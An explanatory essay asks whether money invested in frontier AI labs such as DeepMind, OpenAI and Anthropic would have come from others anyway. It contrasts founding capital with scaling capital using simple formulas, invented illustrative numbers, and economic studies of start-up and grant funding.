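# Funding that decides whether an AI lab exists and funding that decides how large it grows

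## What is the argument that an AI lab's money would have come anyway?

The replacement argument is that a funder's money made little difference to a company because others would have supplied it. Some people call it the fungibility argument because it depends on one investor's dollar being interchangeable with another's. In artificial intelligence (AI), people use it mostly to defend funders. Several wealthy people who believe AI could end in catastrophe have also paid for its development, and when critics ask why, a common answer is that the companies would have found the money anyway.

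The companies in question are frontier labs, which train AI models about as capable as the best in existence. DeepMind started in Britain in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit whose founders included Elon Musk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 when a group of researchers left OpenAI, partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention.

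### How a lab gets its money

A frontier lab spends most of its money on chips and people. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the lab has to pay for the hardware and electricity long before the model earns anything. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, said in April 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy. Good researchers are also scarce, and Tallinn said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had ended up paying billions to attract them.

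A young company without revenue raises such sums in funding rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors. One of them, the lead investor, usually negotiates the share price and other terms, and the rest invest on the same terms. The first large round is the Series A, and the next is the Series B.

Suppose a company is raising $100 million by selling new shares, and an investor who promised $10 million backs out. In a hot market, when investors offer more money than the available start-ups need, the founders may be able to replace that investor with one phone call, because others have already asked for more shares than they could get. If few investors believe in the company, the founders may not find a replacement, and the funding round may fail.

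To judge what the person who backed out would have changed by staying in, one has to guess what would have happened if a given funder had not paid, because nobody can observe it. If an investor pays and the lab trains a better model a year later, the investor's effect is the difference between that year and the same year without the investment. Every claim about whose money mattered depends on a guess of this kind, and some guesses have much better support than others.

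### The argument in steps

The replacement argument has four premises, including the part that makes it a reason to invest as well as an excuse for having invested.

1. If one investor declines, the founders will look for the same sum elsewhere.
2. Other investors will supply it, soon enough and on terms good enough for the founders to carry on with their plan.
3. How fast the lab develops AI depends on how much money it has, and hardly at all on whose money it is.
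4. An investor who worries about the dangers will use a shareholder's influence and profits more carefully than the replacement would have done.

The conclusion is that a worried investor should put the money in, because declining would not slow the lab down and would give up a chance to make things safer.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about willing investors, particularly the words "soon enough". A lab that raises its money eighteen months late may already have lost its founders to other jobs. The claim that the source of the money hardly matters is also somewhat in tension with the claim that a careful shareholder does some good. Both can be true if the shareholder influences safety but not speed, though a shareholder who persuaded a lab to hold back a dangerous model would affect safety and speed together.

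Tallinn gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, and he described his philosophy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care." In a later interview on Manifold, he said he invested in AI companies to have a voice inside them and to displace investors who do not care. He also said he tried not to accelerate the companies, so he always stayed a small investor.

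That constraint fits oddly with full displacement. If every dollar from Tallinn displaced exactly one dollar from somebody else, a large investment would accelerate a lab no more than a small one, so concern about acceleration would give him no reason to stay small. The rule makes sense for someone who suspects that displacement is partial and that some of each dollar is new money for the lab. The word "small" is also debatable, since Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Leading the round does not prove that it depended on him, because someone else might have led it, though whether anyone would have is disputed.

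By the time he spoke to Semafor, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, had organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI experiments, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded had declined to sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs. In 2026 he told Manifold that each stakeholder had less say as the company and its board grew, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to delay the release of a powerful model called Mythos.

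All of this counts against the premise about influence, but it has no bearing on whether other investors would have paid. An investor in Tallinn's position could lose hope of steering a lab and still consistently claim that the money did no harm. That weaker defence depends entirely on other investors having been willing to provide the money instead.

### The opposite claim

Other people with the same fears drew nearly the opposite conclusion about their own past. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Habryka and Pace (2023) explained why their organisation was closing a shared office in Berkeley, California. Most of the people who worked there belonged to the rationality community, the effective altruism movement, or both. The rationality community grew up around LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and persistently about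 the danger of AI. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

The post reproduces messages from staff to the office's members. In one, from January 2023, Oliver Habryka wrote that the two communities, together with the ideas of AI safety researchers, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain. But it felt to him as if "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", where "timelines" means how soon AI will reach human-level ability or beyond.

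This is weak evidence, because it is an insider's impression, hedged twice, with no dates or sums. An older message in the same post, from October 2022, comes closer to an argument. In it, Habryka wrote that people worried about advanced AI had been responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it, which he took to suggest that their effect had been large. But others might have done that work in their absence, just as other funders might have supplied the money. Habryka also wrote that people who think about general AI all day seemed to make faster progress than the average AI researcher, which would make them hard to replace. He allowed that plain intelligence or a taste for strange ideas might explain the difference.

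The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage about the three labs in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He accepted the claim of influence but gave it what he called "a different valence", offering congratulations where Habryka had been close to remorse. Cowen argued that nobody takes a real interest in AI safety until there is AI progress to worry about. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists because he thought talk of doom puts AI in the hands of the national security establishment, a reason that has little to do with funding. He and Habryka disagree about whether the influence was good but agree that it was large. However, Cowen brought no new evidence on how the labs began, so his agreement adds little to Habryka's impression.

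Landau-Taylor (2025) restated the charge in more detail in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He wrote that DeepMind relied on the rationalists for its early funding, but his account of OpenAI's founding is about the inspiration its founders took from Yudkowsky's arguments and from a Future of Life Institute conference. According to Semafor, Tallinn offered to support OpenAI's safety research but in the end put no money into the company. So the claim about three labs was always partly about ideas and introductions, which a venture capitalist with a spare $10 million does not obviously replace.

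### Two questions under one name

Tallinn's defence and Habryka's regret can both be right because they address different questions. Tallinn was talking about what one investor's money does when other investors are ready to buy the same shares, while Habryka was talking about whether certain companies would exist. It is possible that a dozen other investors were willing to supply the last $10 million in a lab's round, and that there would have been no round without the people and ideas around that lab.

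Tallinn and Habryka were also talking about different actors, since Tallinn said "I" and Habryka said "we". Suppose a lab needs $100 million and has twelve possible backers, all from the same worried community and each able to invest $10 million. Any one of them can truthfully say that the round would have closed without them. If all twelve invest on that reasoning, the lab opens, though it would not have opened if they had all stayed away. One investor's money can therefore be replaceable even when the community's money is not, and a defense of the whole community has to show that there were backers outside it.

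Tallinn had mixed views about Anthropic's creation. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation", because another lab might add to the competition and speed everyone up. Habryka shared this worry, writing that supporting Anthropic amounts to "adding another player to an AI arms race" unless one trusts its leaders. Economists call the arrival of a new competitor "entry". Race dynamics are the ways in which competitors then speed up, or spend less on safety, in response to one another.

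In a 2026 interview, Tallinn gave an example of what the entry of new labs might do. He said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, planned for a while to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that lead to make AI safer. The plan stopped working after OpenAI, and later Anthropic and Musk's xAI, were founded, because talent and ideas moved between the labs and kept them close together. This is one investor's recollection of another man's strategy, and it doesn't show how much any single newcomer mattered. Still, the harm Tallinn describes comes from the number of labs, so trimming a few million dollars from one lab's round would not have given Hassabis his lead back. The account is also awkward for Tallinn, because he led Anthropic's first funding round.

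Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI served a different purpose. The large charitable funder, which has ties to effective altruism, gave the existing lab $30 million over three years. In *OpenAI general support*, it said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board, more than from the money. A funder can reason that way if it thinks the lab will continue without its grant.

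Even so, an existing lab can run short of money. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant pointed out that when an expensive experiment disappoints, whether a lab drops the approach or tries again may depend on how much cash it has left. On this view, the question is whether OpenAI could have raised the $30 million from someone else, at any valuation, when its money was about to run out. A lab's age is therefore only a rough guide to whether its funding can be replaced.

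Money added to a lab that already has willing investors makes that lab a little larger or faster, whereas money a lab needed in order to start adds a competitor, which changes how the other labs behave.

Founding capital is money without which a lab would not exist or would have started much later, while scaling capital determines how large the lab grows. Funding of either kind is decisive if nobody else would have supplied it in time, so even an early investment is not decisive if other investors were ready to make it. The argument that the money would have come anyway is strongest for late investments in a hot market, because the lab already exists and other investors want its shares.

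Whether the argument holds for a particular lab depends on who else was ready to fund it when it began and how long the founders could have waited. If nobody else was ready, it also matters whether rival labs changed their plans when the new lab appeared, and whether its founders would otherwise have done much the same work at another company. If many other investors were ready, even the founding money could have been replaced, and the worried investor's defence may hold for the first cheque as well as the last.

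## Why does founding money have a different effect from money in a later round?

Economists distinguish growth in the number of firms in an industry (the extensive margin) from growth in their average size (the intensive margin). Founding capital adds a lab, so it affects the extensive margin. Scaling capital makes an existing lab larger, so it affects the intensive margin.

Adding firms doesn't always matter more than enlarging them. Sedláček and Sterk (2014), in *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle*, compared employment among American companies grouped by the year they started. Among five-year-old companies, differences in average size accounted for about 69% of the variation between groups, and differences in the number of companies accounted for the rest. However, Sedláček and Sterk also estimated that conditions in the year companies started drove at least 90% of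 the variation, largely because some years produced more companies of a kind that could grow large. The size companies reach therefore depends partly on how they start. Counting labs is not enough, because an extra lab's effect depends on what it does and how its rivals respond.

### The two formulas

Both formulas below measure an effect in time, meaning how much earlier the best AI models reach a given level of ability because a particular funder paid. For an investor who fears the technology, a positive number is a cost. The formula for scaling capital is:

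effect = q × m × g

Here q is the chance that nobody else would replace the money, m is the amount invested, and g is the progress, measured in time, that each extra dollar buys. If an investor puts in $10 million and there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have, the lab has $2 million more on average because of that investor. Multiplying the $2 million by g gives the resulting progress.

The formula for founding capital is:

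effect = q × f × (L + R)

In this case, q is the chance that the lab would never have started without the funder, and f is the chance that the new lab reaches the frontier. If it does, L is how far its own work moves the frontier, and R is how much further its rivals move the frontier in response. For simplicity, the formula leaves out any effect of a lab that never reaches the frontier.

The founding formula leaves out the sum m because a lab either starts or doesn't. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who wants to move a lump of rock that takes two people to lift. A farmer who tried one worker, saw no result and assumed that the next would do no better would never hire anybody, even though two workers could move the whole lump. They were criticising charity evaluators who predict the value of the next dollar from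 the value of the last one. Investors could make the same mistake with labs. Dividing the industry's progress by its spending gives a reasonable estimate of g, but an investor can learn very little from it about what happens if a lab is $10 million short of the minimum it needs to open.

The response term, R, can be negative. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) similarly splits the social value of a new firm into the firm's own profit and the loss that follows when existing firms produce less. Mankiw and Whinston called this loss the business-stealing effect and expected to find it in most markets. In their simplest example, demand is a straight line and each firm chooses how much to produce. If two such firms sell about 33 units each and a third enters, each ends up selling 25. The two existing firms cut about 17 units between them, so the newcomer's 25 units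 raise the total by only about 8.

A new AI lab can take researchers and chips from its rivals in much the same way. If the rivals lose less progress than the new lab adds, founding it still speeds AI up, but by less than the lab's own contribution. If they lose more, L + R is below zero and founding the lab slows AI down.

Rivals may also work harder. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2008) examined how British companies responded when foreign firms opened new sites in their industries. In technologically advanced industries, companies patented more and their productivity grew faster, which the researchers attributed to the hope of surviving by innovating. In industries that lagged far behind, the threat of entry discouraged innovation because companies had little hope of winning. Frontier labs look more like the advanced industries,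 which suggests a positive R. But a foreign manufacturer opening a British plant is only distantly comparable to a new AI lab, and better evidence on the size of R would have to come from the labs' own histories.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formulas. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an established lab and the money is 95% replaceable, so q is 5% and the lab is $5 million richer on average. Suppose also that the industry spends $100 billion a year and progress is proportional to spending. Then the extra $5 million buys a twenty-thousandth of a year of progress, or about 26 minutes.

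Now suppose the $100 million goes to a new lab instead, and there is a 5% chance that the lab would not exist without it. Suppose also that a frontier lab's existence moves the frontier by six months, counting both L and R. If the new lab is certain to reach the frontier, the expected effect of the money is 5% of six months, or about nine days. If the lab has a 20% chance of reaching the frontier, the expected effect is a little under two days.

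| Use of the $100 million | q | f | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab, 95% replaceable | 5% | – | 26 minutes |
| Established lab, no replacement possible | 100% | – | 8.8 hours |
| New lab, certain to reach the frontier | 5% | 1 | 9 days |
| New lab, one in five chance of reaching it | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8 days |

When q is the same for both, it cancels out of the comparison. However replaceable the money is, the founding money then has 500 times the effect of the scaling money if f is 1, and 100 times if f is 0.2.

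The two effects can be equal only if founding money is much easier to replace. The founding effect would fall to 26 minutes if q were 0.01% with f at 1, or 0.05% with f at 0.2, so the founders would have to be at least 99.95% sure of finding another backer. Even if nobody could replace the established lab's $100 million, a founding cheque would match its 8.8-hour effect with a q of 0.2% if f is 1, or 1% if f is 0.2.

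These percentages are too small for an investor to estimate. Nobody can tell a 99.9% chance of finding another backer from a 99.99% chance. If the other assumptions are right, an investor who says a new lab would "almost certainly" have found the money elsewhere has not shown that the investment was harmless.

### Which assumptions produce the gap

Most of the gap comes from the assumed six months of progress. If $100 billion buys a year of progress, six months is worth $50 billion, or 500 times the $100 million founding investment. The example therefore assumes that founding money can lead to something worth far more than the investment, so its larger effect is unsurprising.

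That assumption could be true. A successful lab might spend $50 billion that would otherwise have gone into property or oil, and then L alone would be six months. But if the later investors would otherwise have backed rival labs, the rivals lose $50 billion, R is minus six months, and the new lab only changes where the money goes. Mankiw and Whinston describe a comparable case in which firms behave as a cartel and total output stays the same however many enter.

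Replaceability therefore matters twice. The founders might have found another first backer, which lowers q. The money the lab raises later might also have gone to AI anyway, which lowers L + R. Because of this second effect, an investor who was decisive in starting a lab could still have had little effect on the speed of AI.

The comparison also depends on the size of the industry. If the industry spent $1 billion a year, the net $5 million would be half a percent of a year's spending, worth about 1.8 days, which is as much as the founding money achieves when f is 0.2. At $1 trillion a year, the figure Tallinn gave for spending on AI infrastructure, the same $5 million would be worth less than three minutes, though it is also harder to believe that one more lab would move the frontier by six months in an industry that large.

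Progress is probably not proportional to spending either. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. In the comments, he guessed that raising total AI investment by 2–5% for a single year would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by less than a week. The proportional rule would give 7 to 18 days. If Christiano is right, the 26 minutes is too high, and so is any estimate of L that uses the same rule.

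The same discussion points to a problem with the scaling formula, which leaves out how rivals respond. ChatGPT came from an existing lab, but Oliver Habryka, replying to Christiano, argued that its release had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the release led to about $10 billion of extra AI investment and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to race dynamics. Christiano guessed that the release would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks.

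Both guesses rest on little data. But if either is roughly right, a single product from an existing lab can have an effect measured in weeks, and a funding round that paid for such a product would need its own R. So the example probably understates the effect of some later rounds. Those rounds differ from ordinary ones because the money lets a lab do something that makes its rivals change their plans.

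### When a replacement comes late

So far, the founders have either found another backer at once or never found one. They might also find one a year later. An extra term covers that possibility:

effect = f × [q × (L + R) + s × D]

Here s is the chance that the replacement backer arrives late, and D is how far the delay would hold back the frontier if the lab eventually reached it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no replacement ever appears, a 10% chance that one appears a year late, and an 85% chance that one appears in time. If the lab's late start would hold back the frontier by 30 days, the extra term adds three days when f is 1, raising the total from about nine days to twelve. When f is 0.2, the total is about two and a half days.

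Christiano made a similar point about ChatGPT. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and thought it more reasonable to ask "how many dollars of investment" had moved "how far forward in time." On that view, even if the money would have come eventually, the length of the delay still matters.

Delay matters less for scaling capital. If an established lab's $100 million arrives six months late, the lab is short of money in the meantime and then catches up at least partly. In the example, the loss cannot exceed the 8.8 hours that the whole sum was worth. For a new lab, a late start may also reduce f, because the researchers it hoped to hire may have gone elsewhere. The formula does not account for this, since it uses the same f whether the lab starts late or on time.

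### Early money and decisive money

Neither formula includes the date of an investment. Investing first is weak evidence of having made a lab possible, though people often credit the first investors with that. In *Leading The Parade*, John Wentworth compares many famous scientists to the person who walks at the front of a marching band. If that person turned into a side street, the band would probably continue along its route.

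Wentworth's example is calculus. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz worked it out at about the same time, so neither made much difference to when the world got it. He contrasts it with Claude Shannon's theory of information. The work Shannon built on had been available for about 20 years, and nobody else had made much progress towards the main ideas. Wentworth concludes that the important question is "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?"

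Offers and rejections can help show whether a lab would have existed without a particular investor's money. If several investors made offers at about the same time, the money the founders took was early but probably not decisive. If the founders had spent a year asking and had only one offer, that offer probably was decisive. Rejections are much better evidence than the date of the investment, but they are not conclusive, because founders often stop looking once they have the money, and the next investor might have agreed.

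There may also be no other funder to take the first one's place. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly withdrew some early advice from the organisation, which helps people choose careers that do good. The organisation had argued that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the job. It still thought the argument was good but gave it less weight, because when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. Money is easier to replace than a surgeon, but investors willing to back a strange project with no revenue may be rarer than people with money to invest.

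Money in a later round can also determine whether a lab survives, if the lab is running out of cash and would close without it. The founding formula then fits the investment better than the scaling formula, because the money affects how many competitors there are. L and R cover only what the lab and its rivals do after the investment.

### Judging only the labs that succeeded

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all reached the frontier, so it is correct to set f to 1 when working out what their first backers' investments did. But it is wrong to use that value to judge whether those investments were reasonable at the time, or whether somebody should fund the next lab, because investors have to decide before they know which labs will succeed.

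Suppose a funder backs ten new labs, each with a 20% chance of reaching the frontier, and two of them reach it. With the invented numbers, each of those two investments moved the frontier by nine days and the other eight had no effect, so the average is 1.8 days per investment. Someone who studied only the two famous labs would estimate the average at nine days, which is five times too high.

Looking only at successful labs can also distort the estimate of q. Founders good enough to reach the frontier probably appealed to other investors, so their labs may have been easier to fund than the ones that failed. Or they may have been harder to fund, if their ideas seemed absurd to almost every investor at the time. In either case, it isn't safe to multiply an average q by an average f, because the result depends on whether anyone else would have funded the particular labs that were going to succeed.

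### Adding up the people a lab could not do without

A lab needs more than money to start. A comment on Christiano's post gives the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company without the other. If the company moves the frontier by six months, then each founder made a six-month difference, because without either one there would be no company. The two figures add up to a year, twice the company's actual effect. If the company also could not have started without a particular funder, the total rises to eighteen months.

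*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each individual figure is correct but that adding them is a mistake. To find one founder's effect, we imagine a world without that founder, in which the other does what they would have done alone, whereas to find their joint effect, we imagine a world without either. Because these are different worlds, the two individual effects need not add up to the joint effect.

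Christiano suspected Habryka of a similar error. He listed many other things that had influenced AI investment, from Google's decisions to the surprising effectiveness of new model designs, and objected that together they had to account for 100% of the variance, "not 100000%." Variance measures how widely a quantity swings. Christiano later defended Habryka's estimate by pointing out that the variances have to add up but the effects do not. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each push it up or down by $10 billion. This is possible because variance adds the squares of the effects, and many of the pushes cancel out. A long list of large effects is therefore a good reason to check for a mistake, but it doesn't prove there is one.

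Individual effects can also add up to less or more than the combined effect. In the earlier case of a lab that needs ten backers and has twelve, each backer has an effect of zero, even though together they founded the lab. If only ten such backers existed, each would be necessary and would have an effect of six months. Those effects would add up to five years, even though the lab moved the frontier by only six months.

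In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends a method from game theory that avoids both results. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. With twelve backers, the lab becomes possible when the tenth joins. Each backer is tenth in a twelfth of the orders, so each gets a twelfth of the six months, or about 15 days. With exactly ten backers, each gets a tenth, or about 18 days. The shares always add up to six months.

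One of Sempere's examples is close to the worried investor's defence. Suppose ten people could each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it publicly, and that the first release does all the damage. If all ten release it, each can say that the other nine would have done the damage anyway. If we count each person's effect separately, nobody did any harm, while the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

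That makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide blame, but it can be a bad guide to a single decision. In the discussion under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, the author imagines a $2 contribution that would make a project worth $1 billion succeed. A donor who claimed only a billionth of the credit would value the contribution at $1 and keep the $2, and the $1 billion would be lost. Another participant replied that the calculation should also subtract what everyone else gave up to take part, which might fix the example. But if the other contributors' choices are fixed, comparing the outcomes of giving and not giving is enough to get the right answer.

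Sempere gives an example of the opposite failure. Twenty people can either join one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do something alone that is worth 10. If each looks only at the difference they would make to the joint project, all twenty join it and produce 100, when they could have produced 200 separately. Because their choices depend on one another, they need to compare what the whole group would produce under each option.

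The same goes for the lab's twelve backers if they tend to follow the same reasoning. They are in effect choosing a policy for the whole group, and the result of that policy is the full six months. Working out each backer's fair share afterwards is harder because it requires knowing what every possible combination of founders and funders would have achieved. Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators never have that much information about aid projects, and it is hard to see how anyone could have it about a lab that might never have opened.

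## What does research on start-ups show about first money and later money?

Nobody has measured q for AI labs, where q is the chance that no other funder would have provided the money, because there are too few labs to study. Economists have come closer to measuring it for ordinary start-ups by following companies that asked for money and didn't get it. If most of those companies raised the same sum elsewhere, the funders who turned them away were replaceable.

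Companies that get funding usually do better than companies that don't. But investors try to pick good companies, and many of those would have done well anyway. Regression discontinuity deals with this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores 80 or more. Applicants who scored 79 and 80 are nearly identical, so if those who scored 80 later earn much more, the scholarship is probably the reason. We can learn little from this comparison about applicants who scored 40 or 98.

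### Companies that angel groups almost funded

Angel investors are wealthy people who put their own money into young companies, often through groups that hear pitches together. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) used the records of two American groups from 2001 to 2006. At the larger one, Tech Coast Angels, members noted which companies they thought worth pursuing, without committing to invest. The group funded 17% of the companies that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24, because a deal needed a critical mass of members behind it.

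The researchers compared companies just above that threshold with companies just below it. They made a similar comparison at the other group, CommonAngels, using the scores its members gave after each pitch. This left 130 companies. At Tech Coast Angels, the companies above and below the threshold looked much alike when they pitched. They were in similar industries and had an average of 11 to 13 employees.

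Landing above the threshold raised a company's chance of getting the group's money by about 32 percentage points. By the end of 2010, companies above it were 22 to 25 points more likely to still be operating, and they had 12 to 14 more employees on average.

The survival gap is suspiciously large. Only about 32 in every 100 companies owed their funding to the threshold, so to explain the gap, the money would have had to keep more than two thirds of those 32 from failing. The sample was small, so chance may have inflated the gap, or the more popular companies may have been better in ways the researchers couldn't see.

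A less prominent result is the most useful for the replacement argument. Companies above the threshold were only 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to receive venture finance from any source, including the angel group. So of every 32 companies that got the group's money because they crossed the threshold, about 16 would otherwise have found venture money elsewhere, which makes q roughly one half. Kerr and colleagues did not make this calculation, and they thought their threshold was too blurred for precise estimates. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value of q could be close to zero or one.

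The figure is probably too high for companies that many investors want to fund. The researchers left out companies that withdrew their requests, most of which did so because venture capital firms had funded them first. Those companies could most easily replace the angels' money.

Crossing the threshold made no clear difference to whether a company raised further money later. Kerr and colleagues suggested that the angels' advice and business contacts may have helped more than their cash. If so, an investor who offered the same sum without advice would not have fully replaced them, which counts against the premise that it hardly matters whose money a company takes. But the two angel groups studied were among the largest and most professional in the United States, and the researchers expected most angels to have less effect.

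### A small grant and a larger one

Government grants come closer to isolating the effect of money. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which takes no shares in the companies it funds. A Phase 1 grant of up to $150,000 pays for about nine months of early testing. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million for longer or more advanced demonstrations. In a set of slides, Howell (2017) compared the two phases to seed and Series A rounds at the small end of start-up finance.

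Companies apply to narrow competitions, such as one for solar-powered water desalination. Officials rank the applicants before they know how many grants a separate office will allow. A typical competition has about 11 applicants and one or two winners. Howell compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers across several hundred competitions held between 1995 and 2013.

A Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Of 100 winners near the cut-off, about ten would have raised venture capital anyway, nine raised it because of the grant, and 81 never raised any. The grant was therefore decisive for nearly half of the winners that raised venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that more than half of the effect appeared within a year.

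Howell found little sign that the grant worked as a seal of approval. Once she took account of who had won, companies that officials ranked highly did no better afterwards than companies they ranked lower, so investors would have learned little about a company's quality from its win. Howell concluded that the money mattered because it paid for tests that showed investors the technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the testing had helped it raise the money.

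The larger grant had a much smaller effect. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) matched applicants to patent and census records. The table combines its results with the venture capital results.

| Outcome | Phase 1, up to $150,000 | Phase 2, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | No consistent effect |
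| Patents, weighted by citations | Rose about 250% | Roughly doubled |
| Employees | Rose about 19% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | Rose about 15% | No clear effect |

The Phase 2 estimates are less reliable. Each competition had few applicants, so the 2019 analysis compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. If the winners were better companies to begin with, this comparison would overstate Phase 2's benefit. The venture capital estimates are also imprecise. But even if Phase 2 raised the chance of venture capital by 12 percentage points, the top of the plausible range, it would have cost nearly seven times as much as Phase 1 for a slightly larger gain.

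The companies that applied for Phase 2 were also not typical. About 37% of Phase 1 winners never applied, and 19% of those raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8% or 9% of the companies that did apply. The first grant had already helped many of the most attractive companies raise private money. That money could replace a second grant, so they did not think the paperwork worthwhile.

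This evidence fits the distinction between founding and scaling capital, but imperfectly. The median applicant was six years old, so Phase 1 rarely decided whether a company existed. The Howell paper of 2014 also found no robust effect on survival, although Howell's later summary of the research lists survival among the gains. Both grants were also smaller and earlier than an AI lab's later rounds. The clearest lesson is that a first payment can have a large effect if it produces the evidence other investors are waiting for, while a second payment may add little to that evidence.

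Howell also could not tell whether the programme increased total investment in energy start-ups. The venture capital that winners attracted might otherwise have gone to companies that never applied. To check whether winners took investment from losing applicants, she looked at competitors based in the same city, who would probably approach the same investors. The grant's effect was about the same among them as elsewhere, so she found no sign that winners had taken investment from losing applicants.

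### When early money makes little difference

In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell describes several later studies with mixed results.

One study examined the US Air Force's version of the same grant programme. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. Winning one of these had no measurable effect on a company's chance of raising venture capital. After 2018, the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed, and winning one of those did raise the chance. The open competitions attracted more companies that were new to defence work, but even among companies that entered both kinds, winning an open competition had a larger effect. In both the Energy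 Department and Air Force programmes, grants to larger companies that won repeatedly seemed to displace private investment.

Another study found that the tax credits American states offer to angel investors increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not appear to produce more high-tech companies or more jobs. Some of the investors were company insiders or relatives of the founder who would have invested anyway. This is good evidence for the replacement argument, and it concerns early investments, where the argument should be weakest.

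A third study followed university researchers who lost federal funding. The loss nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up and doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent, partly because private companies replaced some of the funding and kept the rights to the results. Research could therefore continue with private money but lead to fewer new companies. This finding is the most directly relevant to founding because it measures whether researchers start companies at all.

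### What changes in a hot market

When investors have more money than usual, some of it goes into higher prices. Gompers and Lerner (2000) found in *Money chasing deals?* that venture funds paid higher valuations for new investments after more money flowed into the funds, especially in states that already had the most venture capital activity. If investors value a start-up at $40 million before putting in $10 million, they get 20% of the company. If competition pushes that valuation to $90 million, the same $10 million buys 10%. The company raises the same amount, but its founders keep a larger share.

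An investor who declines in such a market may therefore change the price more than the amount raised, as the replacement argument predicts.

However, a hot market also changes which companies get started. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They classed each quarter as active or less active by how many start-ups got a first round.

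| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed by the end of 2010 | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors in active quarters took bigger risks on more unusual companies. More of these companies failed, but the successes were worth more, even among companies that went public in the same year. The successes also held more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Careless investing could explain the higher failure rate, but it should also have made the successes less valuable. The most experienced investors took bigger risks too, so an influx of amateurs cannot explain the whole pattern. Without the years 1998 to 2000, the height of the internet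 bubble, the link between active quarters and failure was less than half as strong, but it did not disappear.

Plentiful money seems to lead investors to back companies they would otherwise have refused. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether exciting inventions had instead attracted the money, with the money itself changing nothing. They looked at how much investors had put into leveraged buyout funds one to two years earlier. These funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to treat buyout and venture funds as one category and put more into both at once. When the researchers used only the part of the venture boom that they could trace to this habit, the link between plentiful money and risky start-ups grew stronger.

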